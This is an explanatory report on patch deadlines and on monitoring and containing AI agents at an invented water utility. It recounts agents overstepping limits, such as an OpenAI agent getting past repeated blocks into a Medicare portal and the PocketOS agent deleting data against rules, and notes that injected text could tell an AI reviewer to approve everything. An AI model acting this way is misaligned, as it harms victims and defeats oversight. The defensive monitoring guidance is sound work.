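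| **Exposed, not in KEV** | 3 days | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| **Not exposed, in KEV** | 3 days + triage | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| **Not exposed, not in KEV** | 60 days | 60 days | Next upgrade | Next upgrade |

"Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild of the system. All the deadlines are in calendar days.

Any three "yes" answers lead to a three-day deadline. With fewer, the deadline depends on which answers are "yes". A flaw in the KEV catalog is always due within 14 days, but one that gives total control and meets no other condition can wait for the next upgrade.

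Secondary accounts get some of the combinations wrong. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) gives every KEV flaw that allows total control a three-day deadline with triage, but the deadline is 14 days if the system is not exposed and attackers cannot automate the exploit. Automox makes the more dangerous mistake of giving a longer deadline to a KEV flaw on an unexposed system when the flaw is automatable and allows total control. That flaw is still due in three days, with triage. *How CISA's BOD 26-04 changes vulnerability prioritization*, by DePinto and Wang, reproduces the directive's table, which matches CERT/CC's in all 16 cases.

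CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions for each CVE, so an operator only has to work out whether its own system is exposed. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, warns that the information on automation and control may be incomplete or hard to verify. Staff who don't know whether a system is exposed should assume it is, which is CISA's default according to Automox.

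A network scan can miss exposed systems that open files from outsiders. Attackers could exploit the Cisco flaw by emailing a crafted attachment, and an AI agent that reads customers' attachments could bring such a file to a computer with no direct connection to the internet. The utility therefore treats any system that opens outsiders' files as exposed, which is stricter than a plain reading of the definition.

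Agencies have to meet the deadlines from 7 December 2026, 180 days after CISA issued the directive. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for federal use, chose the same date for its new vulnerability rules. A supplier that sells to federal agencies may therefore already be working to similar deadlines, and a utility can ask for the same ones. CISA has "strongly encouraged" critical infrastructure operators to adopt the method, according to AFCEA.

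### Four findings at the invented utility

| Finding | CVSS | Exposed | In KEV | Automatable | Total control | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff login gateway | 8.1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 3 days + triage |
| Compression library in the customer portal | 7.5 | Yes | No | Yes | No | 14 days |
| Maintenance database | 9.8 | No | No | Yes | Yes | 60 days |
| Pump controllers | 9.0 | No | No | No | Yes | Next upgrade |

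If the utility sorted these vulnerabilities by CVSS score, staff would begin with the database and the pump controllers, which outsiders cannot reach. The gateway would come third, although attackers are already exploiting its flaw elsewhere.

If CISA adds the database flaw to the KEV catalog, one answer changes from "no" to "yes", and the deadline drops from 60 days to three, with triage. Automox writes that the deadline is counted from when CISA lists the flaw or when the agency finds it, whichever comes first. Taken literally, this would make a 40-day-old finding overdue as soon as CISA listed the flaw. The utility instead counts its three days from the listing.

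A deadline can also get longer. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, notes that removing a system from the internet can change the deadline. If the utility disconnected the gateway from the internet, it would have 14 days to fix the flaw, and the table would no longer call for triage. The utility should still do the triage, because an intruder could have broken in before the gateway was disconnected.

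A new KEV entry can change a finding's deadline a lot, so staff need to compare all open findings with the catalog every day. If no deadline has changed for months, the comparison may have stopped working. Staff can test it by adding one of their own findings to a copy of the catalog and checking that its deadline changes.

### Looking for an intruder before installing the fix

When CISA issued the directive, it noted that an update fixes a vulnerability but generally does not remove an attacker who has already exploited it (ExecutiveGov, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). Triage has to begin before the update because a restart erases the computer's memory, which may contain traces of the attack.

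CISA's guidance gives agencies a timetable that starts when a flaw enters the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. Within two hours, they decide whether triage is necessary and set up a way to communicate that does not depend on the affected systems. Within 24 hours, they save the evidence, install the most urgent updates and begin containing affected systems. They spend the second day analysing the evidence and write a report on the third.

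Staff should look for evidence beyond the affected device. In the Ivanti attack, the manufacturer's integrity checker could miss the attackers' activity. Cisco warned that attackers with full control of its gateway might delete traces, and advised customers to check firewall and network logs stored elsewhere.

Four IT staff are unlikely to manage all this while also running the utility's systems. A contract with an outside investigation firm would help if signed in advance. The firm needs to know how to save the gateway's memory and logs, so staff should have it practise on a test device.

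### Whether three days is fast enough

CISA tried the method on data from one large, unnamed civilian agency. About 1% of the findings fell into the three-day group, and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. At the same rates, the utility would have about six urgent findings and could postpone at least 360, leaving a manageable amount of work for the next two months. But CISA has published only these rough shares, and an operator with more exposed or neglected equipment could have many more urgent findings.

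Chris Butera of CISA says it chose a three-day deadline over a 24-hour one because it thinks agencies can meet it, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026). Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) section, is "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies can meet the three-day deadline today, and he expects such deadlines to be common. Wiley calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic".

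Petrunov makes the opposite complaint, that 72 hours may be too long if attacks can start within 24 hours. He is right about the first response. Attackers exploited Ivanti's flaws before a fix existed, so even an operator that installed every update immediately would have been vulnerable.

The utility can resolve part of this disagreement by setting one deadline for restricting access and another for the repair. Palo Alto Networks had no complete workaround for its October flaw, but customers could reduce the risk by letting only trusted internal addresses reach the management page of their firewalls. This takes minutes and gives staff more time to test the update. The utility aims to restrict access within four hours of a KEV listing and to finish the repair within a day if possible and three days at most. If access can't be restricted, someone has to decide whether to take the system offline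 until the update is ready.

Meeting KEV deadlines is harder over weekends and holidays. CISA added ten flaws to the catalog on 25 November, the day before Thanksgiving, and fixes for eight were due that Saturday, as Infobae's *Estados Unidos alertó por 10 fallas que hackers ya explotan en comunicaciones* (2026) reports. CISA also listed two of the Ivanti flaws on a Friday and gave one a Monday deadline. The invented utility has no staff at work on most weekends, so a script compares new KEV entries with its inventory and sends any match to the duty manager's phone. The duty manager needs permission to cut off an exposed system without waiting for the head of IT. Staff can test this process with a fake entry on a Sunday morning.

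### When OT equipment cannot be updated

Three of the flaws from 25 November were in Danfoss controllers that supervise refrigeration systems. One flaw, rated 9.9, lets an attacker run commands remotely. Such equipment is often hard to update quickly because the supplier may not have approved the new software, the process may have to stop during installation, and a failed update can leave a controller unusable.

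Suppose CISA listed the flaw in the utility's pump controllers. The utility would then have 14 days to fix it, usually ten working days, instead of until the next upgrade. Its one crew can update two pumping stations a day, so updating all 60 would take 30 working days. The utility would need three crews to finish on time.

The crew tries the update on the spare controller first, then at a station with a standby pump, where a failure would not interrupt supply. Next, the crew updates the stations with remote connections, since those are the easiest for an intruder to reach. It also saves each controller's current program so that it can restore it if necessary.

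At stations still waiting for the fix, the utility blocks all connections to the controllers except those from one engineering computer, and switches off remote functions that nobody uses. This can protect against more than the unfixed flaw. CISA says attackers inside a network often rely on valid passwords and weak settings instead of software flaws, and that segmented networks and phishing-resistant logins are better protection against this. The drawback is that an engineer at a pumping station can no longer connect with her laptop and has to phone a colleague.

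Temporary restrictions tend to weaken when people make exceptions, for example by opening a connection for a contractor and forgetting to close it. Each postponed update therefore needs an owner, a description of the protection in place until it is installed, and an expiry date. Before extending the date, the owner checks that the spare controller still refuses connections from the office network.

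The directive's "next upgrade" category also needs a time limit in operational technology. An office server may get a major upgrade every few years, but a utility might keep a pump controller for 15 years. The hypothetical utility schedules these fixes for the next planned maintenance shutdown, or reviews them after 12 months if there hasn't been one.

Some flaws are never patched. In November, attackers began to exploit a flaw in Idunno.AntiCsrf, an abandoned package that older websites use to check submitted forms. Its developers had not updated it for many years, and the researchers who disclosed the flaw advised organisations to replace it, according to Help Net Security's *Exploited* (2026). Wiley notes that CISA's guidance does not cover flaws that have no patch. An operator needs its own rule for them, such as replacing the package, or shutting down the part of the website that uses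 it, by the date a patch would have been due.

### Urgent fixes and the seven-day wait

The utility's seven-day wait before installing a new release fits within the 14-day and 60-day deadlines. It conflicts only with the three-day deadline, which would apply to six of the utility's 600 findings if CISA's figure of 1% holds there. The head of IT should therefore rarely have to waive the wait.

An attacker could exploit the waiver by describing a malicious release as an urgent security fix. The utility therefore requires evidence from a source other than the release, such as a KEV entry that names the product or a warning from a national cyber security agency. This check would not expose a malicious release that appeared at the same time as a real emergency, so staff still test the update in the sandbox first.

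They can then install the fix in stages. Action1's product, for example, updates a small test group before the others and by default waits seven days between groups. Petrunov says customers can cut this to hours or minutes for an urgent fix, but problems have less time to appear. The utility might update one laptop at noon, five more at four o'clock and the rest the next morning.

This doesn't work for the staff gateway, because the utility has only one. Staff save its settings, install the update in the evening and test a login from outside. If the update fails, they can restore the old version, but that also restores the flaw, so the gateway has to stay disconnected from the internet until they have a working fix.

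Cutting off access can sometimes remove the conflict. Suppose an exposed test server has an automatable flaw that gives an attacker total control but is not in the KEV catalog. Staff must fix it within three days. If they disconnect the server from the internet, the deadline becomes 60 days and they can keep the normal wait. If the flaw were in the catalog, the deadline would still be three days after disconnection, so they would need a waiver.

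### Counting what remains unfixed

Many organisations report their average time to fix a vulnerability. This average usually includes only finished repairs, so it can look excellent while dangerous flaws stay open. Suppose the utility had 20 findings with a three-day deadline in the past year. It fixed 12 in an average of two days, and the other eight are still open and overdue.

| Measure | Result | What a manager would conclude |
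|---|---|---|
| Average time to fix, closed findings only | 2 days | The team is well within the deadline |
| Fixed on time | 12 of 20 (60%) | Two in five missed the deadline |
| Open and overdue | 8 | Eight urgent flaws still need work |
| Age of the oldest open finding | 71 days | Somebody has probably forgotten it or is stuck |
| Systems scanned in the past week | 133 of 140 | Seven systems may have flaws that nobody has counted |

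The average repair time can even discourage staff from fixing the old findings. If they fixed one after 60 days, the average would rise from 2 days to 6.5, even though the utility would be safer.

Verizon's figures probably have the same limitation. If organisations had fixed only 26% of the KEV vulnerabilities, more than half would still be open, and there would be no median repair time for the full set. The median of 43 days therefore most likely covers only completed repairs.

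Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* recommends reporting the share of findings fixed on time in each of the directive's deadline groups and the share of KEV flaws fixed overall. Tenable sells software that produces such reports, but a spreadsheet is enough for a small operator. Findings with temporary protection should stay in the count of open items, under their own heading, until someone installs the fix.

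The count also depends on the scanner. A computer that is switched off or has moved to another network may disappear from the results, and some tools then mark its findings as fixed. To test for this, staff put an old package with a known flaw on a spare computer that has no network access except to the scanner. After the next scan, the finding should appear with the correct deadline. Staff then switch the computer off without fixing the flaw, and the finding must stay open.

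## Detecting misuse and containing an agent or an intruder

An intruder with a stolen password can enter a fully updated system, and an agent can misuse permissions it needs for its work. The invented utility's logs would record both, but nobody reads them at night. Software has to pick out the few records that justify calling the duty manager, who has to know what to switch off and what to leave running.

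### What should raise an alert

For outside attacks that use AI, CISA advises organisations to watch for bursts of activity, disabled security tools and outgoing traffic that differs from a system's normal operations. An agent that leaves its task looks different. It calls new tools, opens new kinds of data or keeps attempting calls that its permissions forbid. The utility might use these rules:

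| Signal | The utility's rule | Harmless event that also triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Burst of activity | One address fails 50 logins or contacts 20 systems within a minute | The utility's own vulnerability scan |
| Disabled security tool | Security software stops reporting while the computer is still on the network | An update that restarts the software |
| Unusual outgoing traffic | A server contacts a new outside address or sends more than 5 GB in a day | A new backup service |
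| New tool | An agent calls a tool that its inventory entry doesn't list | A supplier's update |
| New data | An agent opens a type of record it has never needed, or 200 customer records in an hour | A burst main that prompts hundreds of emails |
| Repeated refusals | Five refused calls in one task, or 80 in a day | A new task that the permissions don't yet cover |

The rules have to run continuously, because an hourly summary could come too late. MeriTalk cites research by the security company Elastic in which attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. Elastic sells monitoring software and benefits from alarming figures, but this one is compatible with the FBI's report of intruders who gained administrator rights in under three hours.

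Ordinary security products mainly cover the first three signals. Participants in a NIST workshop in May warned that monitoring networks, computers and logins may not reveal prompt injection or unauthorised agent actions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Detecting the other three therefore requires the agents' traces. Staff can test all six rules by triggering them on purpose, for example by stopping the security software on a spare laptop.

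### Fixed rules, learned baselines and AI reviewers

The rules in the table use fixed thresholds that someone chose. Staff can see exactly why a rule fired, but an attacker who makes four forbidden calls in each task stays below the limit of five. Thresholds also go out of date. If the maintenance agent's workload doubles, 80 refusals a day may become normal.

A learned baseline is a statistical description of normal activity, which software builds from past records and compares with new ones. It can catch odd behaviour that nobody thought to write a rule for. However, if an intruder is already inside while the software is building the baseline, the intruder's activity becomes part of it. A patient intruder can also shift the baseline gradually. Outgoing traffic that grows by 2% a day doubles in 35 days, although no single day looks unusual. The utility therefore keeps the fixed 5 GB limit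 alongside any baseline.

The third option is an AI reviewer, a language model that reads a trace and judges whether the agent's actions fit the request. It could flag an agent that was asked about one pump but read the histories of 60 stations. But a malicious leak report in the trace could contain an instruction for the reviewer to approve everything. A reviewer built on the same model as the agent may also make the same errors. According to Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?*, US agencies advise using several monitoring models, ideally from different families, to check one another.

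Chris Painter, president of the AI testing organisation METR, told Congress in October that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read (Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). A utility with 48,000 tool calls a day has the same problem on a smaller scale. It can let an AI reviewer raise and sort alerts, but not dismiss those triggered by fixed rules. A manipulated reviewer could then waste staff time but not hide those alerts. Staff test the reviewer on old traces to which they have added a few harmful calls, including some with text that tells the reviewer to ignore them.

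### Why fewer than 2% of alerts are real

Suppose that 5 of the utility's 48,000 tool calls on one day are harmful. A rule catches 4 of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. This sounds accurate, but 0.5% of 47,995 is about 240. Let *N* be the number of calls, *h* the number of harmful ones, *s* the share of harmful calls the rule catches and *f* the share of harmless calls it flags. The share of alerts that are real is

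*sh* / [*sh* + *f*(*N* − *h*)] = 4 / (4 + 240) ≈ 1.6%.

One person would need just over eight hours to check the 244 alerts at two minutes each. A reviewer who has dismissed 60 false alarms in a row may well dismiss a real alert too. The 244 alerts come from a day with five harmful calls. If only one day in a hundred is like that, the rule produces about 24,000 false alarms for every 4 real alerts, or 6,000 to one.

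According to Digital Magazin's *KI-Agenten handeln über ihren Auftrag hinaus*, the security company BeyondTrust counted 1.28 million commands requested by coding agents in four weeks, or about 46,000 a day. Those commands came from about 132,000 user requests, nearly ten commands per request. One misunderstood request may therefore set off several alerts at once, so grouping alerts by task can shorten the list.

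The utility can also narrow the rule by requiring a second signal, such as a new type of data, before phoning anyone. Suppose this signal is present in 3 of the 4 harmful calls the rule caught and in 5% of its false alarms. Alternatively, the utility can apply the rule only to high-impact calls, meaning those that change, publish or send something. Suppose there are 960 of these a day, including 3 of the 4 harmful calls the rule caught, and the rule still wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless calls.

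| Version of the rule | Harmful calls caught, out of 5 | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All calls | 4 | 240 | 1.6% |
| All calls, with a second signal | 3 | 12 | 20% |
| High-impact calls only | 3 | 5 | 38% |

Both versions miss one harmful call that the original rule caught. The high-impact version might miss a search that copies drawings of the pipe network, because a search changes nothing. Some searches, such as those that return bank details or drawings, should therefore count as high-impact too.

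Combining signals works less well when they have a common cause. A supplier's update may give an agent a new tool that opens new data, so one harmless change produces both signals. If half of the false alarms also had the second signal, 120 would remain and only 2.4% of alerts would be real. Staff should measure this overlap on a month of old records before they rely on a combination. They can list the weaker alerts for weekly review.

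A canary avoids most of the problem because it is a decoy, such as a fake key or customer record, that no legitimate task needs. Almost any use of it therefore justifies a phone call. The same US agencies suggest canaries for detecting agents outside their intended bounds, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The PocketOS agent used a token from a file unrelated to its task, and a fake token might reveal that kind of search. A canary doesn't block misuse, though, and an agent that finds a real token first may never touch the fake one.

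### Six steps to contain an incident

A containment action, such as revoking a credential or isolating a machine, stops an incident from spreading. Suppose an alert at 02:04 shows that the coding agent has used the canary key in its sandbox and then started opening customer records. The duty manager works through six steps.

1. **Preserve evidence.** A script saves the machine's memory, its disk and the agent's task queue. Nobody restarts the machine.
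2. **Revoke credentials.** The duty manager disables the agent's identity at the login server and revokes every key the agent could have read. A test call with each of them must then fail.
3. **Stop queued tasks and sub-agents.** The trace shows which sub-agents the agent started. The duty manager also pauses scheduled jobs, such as one due at six in the morning.
4. **Cut network routes.** The firewall blocks the machine from everything except one computer that the investigators use.
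5. **Check what changed.** Staff look in the receiving systems' logs for altered records, new accounts, new keys, scheduled jobs and changes to approval rules. They start from the first suspicious call, which may be weeks before the alert.
6. **Restore.** Staff rebuild the machine from a copy they know to be clean, correct the altered records and issue new credentials.

Responders collect evidence first because it may be impossible to recreate. Participants at NIST's workshop said that AI systems can respond differently under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. CISA wants teams to practise collecting disk images, files and memory captures so they can do it quickly. The collection script should take no more than five minutes. If the agent is still doing damage, the duty manager revokes its credentials while the script runs.

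Revocation may not take effect immediately. Biometric Update's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* explains that system-wide revocation is not always possible, because some services accept a token without checking with a central server that it is still valid. NIST and CISA recommend that tokens expire within an hour (Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens*). At its usual pace, the coding agent could make about 500 tool calls in that hour, but the utility's five-minute limit reduces this to about 42. The customer database should also be able to reject the agent by name.

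Revoking too many credentials is safer than revoking too few. After some of its own cloud keys leaked into a public repository in May, CISA replaced all administrator credentials in every environment, ExecutiveGov reports. Staff have to revoke a key from another company, such as the model provider, through their account with that company, so the duty manager needs access to that account at night. The order of the steps has one exception. If the cause may be malware that wipes files when someone revokes a token, as in the Tensorlake attack, staff disconnect the machine before revoking any credentials.

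Isolating the machine, as many security teams would do first, may not contain an agent, because the agent can have sessions open in several services and sub-agents running elsewhere. Participants in the NIST workshop therefore called for containment based on what an agent is authorised to do. Such containment is much easier now that each of the utility's agents has its own identity.

### Who may act without further approval

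CISA advises operators to name the people who may carry out containment actions, and to approve and test those actions in advance. Otherwise the duty manager may spend the first hour looking for someone senior to approve containment. The utility's list allows more freedom with actions that are easy to reverse.

| Action | Who may take it alone | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend one office agent | Software, on a few reliable signals; the duty manager | Some work waits until morning |
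| Revoke an agent's keys | Duty manager | Staff have to issue new keys |
| Disconnect an office computer or the customer portal | Duty manager | Customers have to phone in leaks |
| Close remote connections into OT | Duty manager, after phoning the on-call operations engineer | Engineers have to drive to the sites |
| Stop a pump or a treatment process | On-call operations engineer | Homes may lose water or get unsafe water |

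The contact list should name a deputy for each person and be printed, because the incident may take down the system that stores it. Staff can test the list by calling the numbers outside working hours.

Organisational problems can delay a response as much as technical ones. After testing the defences of two organisations, CISA advised others to remove the internal divisions and administrative friction that slow detection and response, according to ExecutiveGov. For example, the utility's IT staff might see an alert about a pump controller but not know whom to call in operations.

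### Why stopping OT can be dangerous

Suppose the duty manager sees an intruder's login on the computer that supervises a treatment works and shuts the works down. The storage tanks hold enough water for about eight hours of average demand, so the taps still run at first. But a shutdown that starts at 2 a.m. continues into the morning peak, and some districts may run out of water in less than eight hours. When pressure falls, dirty groundwater can enter through cracks in the pipes. The utility then has to flush the pipes and test the water before anyone can drink it.

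Stopping equipment suddenly can also cause harm. If a large pump stops abruptly, the moving water can cause a pressure surge strong enough to burst the main. If a chlorine pump stops while the water keeps flowing, untreated water goes to customers.

It is usually safer to cut the remote connections and let the local controllers keep running. The control room may then lose its view of the pumping stations, so crews have to visit them. At half an hour per station, including driving, five crews would need six hours to visit all 60.

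Leaving the equipment running is safe only if the intruder has not already changed its settings. The operations engineer therefore compares the controllers' current programs with the saved copies, starting with the controllers for chlorine. If a setting is dangerous, she switches that process to manual control or stops it in the proper order. The utility writes down the shutdown order for each site in advance and practises it during planned maintenance.

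### Automatic shutdown or a person's decision

The case for automatic shutdown is that it doesn't have to wait for a person. The workshop's participants warned that automated attacks and agent failures may develop faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. If the duty manager needs 20 minutes to wake up, log in and understand an alert, the coding agent could make about 170 more tool calls in that time.

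False alarms are the main argument against automatic shutdown. If each of the 244 alerts suspended an agent for ten minutes, the three agents could lose up to 41 of their combined 72 running hours each day. Attackers could also exploit the shutdowns. Anyone who learned that five refusals suspend the email agent could keep it switched off by sending a few malicious emails every morning.

Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, also warns that an organisation may suspend whole systems unnecessarily if it cannot tell how far an AI incident extends. Good traces reduce this risk because staff can suspend one agent and its sub-agents instead of everything that uses AI.

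Automatic suspension makes sense if the signal is reliable and the utility can tolerate the interruption. The utility's software suspends an office agent that uses a canary or tries to change its own approval rule, and any agent whose logging stops for ten minutes. The duty manager decides how to respond to other alerts, and software never stops OT equipment because of a security alert. The plant's ordinary safety systems, which shut equipment down when a pressure or chemical level becomes dangerous, keep working.

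If software suspends an agent, a person should still decide when it restarts, because an automatic restart after ten minutes would give an attacker another try every ten minutes.

### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents act without instruction. They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, and build on NIST's general guide to incident response. The guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners came out five months earlier, although National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls the ten practices the first government effort to help designers and deployers reduce the risks of agents.

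The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, particularly unreleased ones with reduced safeguards. The advice to preserve a model's weights, for example, is irrelevant to a water utility that rents its models. But National Law Review notes that organisations that only use agents can apply the practices too.

The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Their examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised operation of physical equipment. Actions directed by an attacker count as instructed, so an email agent that obeys an attacker's hidden instruction falls outside the definition. The PocketOS deletion would probably qualify, since nobody asked for it and the written rules forbade it.

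NIST is considering a two-part update to its incident guide, with one part on attacks against AI systems and the other on misuse and malfunction, MeriTalk reports. This distinction helps with investigating causes and collecting statistics, but it is little use early in an incident, when the duty manager cannot yet know why an agent opened the wrong records. The six containment steps are the same in both cases.

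The recovery advice is the most useful part for an operator. Before restarting an agent, staff should check that the monitoring, logging, egress rules, permissions and shutdown mechanism all work, and that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. The utility can run the replay in the sandbox with the saved trace. A manager then records the decision to restart and the remaining risk. The agencies also want organisations to learn from near-misses, events that could foreseeably have become incidents. At the utility, these would include a planted or genuine mistake that an approver caught only by luck.

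### Do the practices leave out victims and identity logs?

Ariel Parnes of the security vendor Mitiga argues in TechRadar that the practices neglect both the organisations that rogue agents harm and the identity logs those organisations need. Mitiga would gain if more organisations collected such logs.

The practices do mention victims, so the charge about victims is wrong if it means they are left out. The practices advise an agent's operator to notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including third parties that were not its final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with the incident responders at those organizations. But this advice is voluntary, and it helps a victim only after the operator has noticed the incident and decided to report it, so Parnes is right that a victim needs its own way to find out.

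The criticism about identity logs is also partly right. The AI incident response practices from NIST, NSA and CISA include least privilege, revoking credentials that an agent has accessed, and keeping records of its tool calls. They also refer to a NIST and CISA report on protecting tokens, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. That report advises organisations to collect data on token use and look for signs of theft or forgery (Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026)), but it leaves the wider risks of agents' access to future guidance.

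Another security vendor, BeyondTrust, reads the same practices very differently. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises an article BeyondTrust sponsored, which calls identity the practices' strongest part, even though they rarely use the word. BeyondTrust sells identity security, so it also has an interest in this reading. The two vendors still agree that an investigator should first ask whose credentials the agent used. A victim can find the answer only in its own logs.

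### The Medicare portal and other late notices

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government heard nothing until 10 September, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts the 84 days from first access on 18 June. The delay was 83 days by Australian dates, because it was already 19 June there. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in parliament to show what happened during the delay.

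| Period | Length |
|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's internal record of it, made by 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, which runs the portal | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the moment staff noticed it | About 36 hours |
| From then to the first checks of the vulnerability | 3 days |

OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, and Albanese said there was no sign so far of a wider compromise. The harm therefore seems to have been small, but the government's systems did not detect the access, and its inquiry is meant to find out why.

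The agent was blocked repeatedly before it reached non-public files, and it reportedly wrote files to an internal server. The operator should probably have spotted both in its logs. The utility can set three alerts for its customer portal: many refused requests from one source followed by a successful one, any attempt by the portal to open files it does not publish, and any new file on the server outside a planned update. These alerts work whether the visitor is a criminal or someone's AI research assistant.

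The operator also needs to keep these logs for long enough. If the Medicare portal had kept its access logs for 60 days, the records of 18 June would have been deleted on 17 August, more than three weeks before the email. With 90 days, staff would have had six days after the email to check them. TechRadar reports delays of 72 days and four months for other incidents, so the utility also applies its 12-month rule for tool calls to the portal's logs.

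Some victims may never receive a notice. Johnson reports that many researchers at AI companies think it possible that hundreds or even thousands of test agents escaped over the summer. Although this is a guess, it gives potential victims a good reason not to rely on being notified.

An operator should also make sure someone reads a warning when it arrives. Services Australia checked the public inbox once a day, and the minister responsible said it attracted hoaxes. The utility texts the duty manager whenever an email reaches its security address. To guard against hoaxes, the manager phones the sender's company on a number from its website and meanwhile searches the logs for the activity described. Staff can test this procedure by having an outsider send a realistic warning on a Saturday.

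### A timed exercise

SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* describes a four-hour tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through a simulated attack. A discussion can show that nobody knows who is in charge, but it can't show that a revoked key still works. The utility therefore runs a practical exercise at 2 a.m. on a weekday, and only the organiser and the on-call operations engineer know the date.

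In this exercise, which does not touch live operational technology, a colleague uses a spare laptop at 02:00 to make a burst of failed logins, turn off the laptop's security software and send a harmless file to an outside address the utility owns. At 02:10, a test copy of the maintenance agent opens a canary record, starts a sub-agent and queues another task for 03:30. At 02:20, the duty manager gets a message that pump 7's settings may have changed. The organiser has also planted 12 changes in test systems, including a new account and an altered approval rule.

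| What the organiser checks | Pass | Invented first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Each alert reaches the duty manager | Within 5 minutes | 3 and 4 minutes |
| Containment starts | Within 15 minutes of the first alert | 22 minutes |
| Evidence | Memory and logs saved before any restart | Pass |
| The test agent's credentials | All fail within 10 minutes of revocation | One worked for 38 minutes |
| Sub-agent and queued task | No tool calls after containment | Queued task ran at 03:30 |
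| The laptop's network access | No connection except to the investigators' computer | Pass |
| Planted changes | All 12 found by noon | 10 found |
| Pump 7 | The duty manager phones the engineer and stops nothing | Pass |
| Both incidents contained | By 03:00 | 03:34 |
| Test agent restored | By 16:00, with every forbidden call still failing | 15:10 |

The 03:00 limit gives the utility one hour to respond to an attack that might take three hours to reach administrator rights. Missing any criterion counts as a failure, even if the total time is within the limit, because a single working key can be enough for an intruder to return.

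In the first exercise, the duty manager lost seven minutes looking for the password to the login server, so the utility puts a sealed copy in the duty manager's safe. The stores system accepted a token that was valid for an hour, so IT shortens the limit to five minutes. The queued task ran because it had its own key, which wasn't in the inventory. Staff missed two planted changes because they searched only from the time of the alert onward. The next exercise takes place on a Sunday with a different duty manager, because one person's good memory could hide a gap in the instructions.
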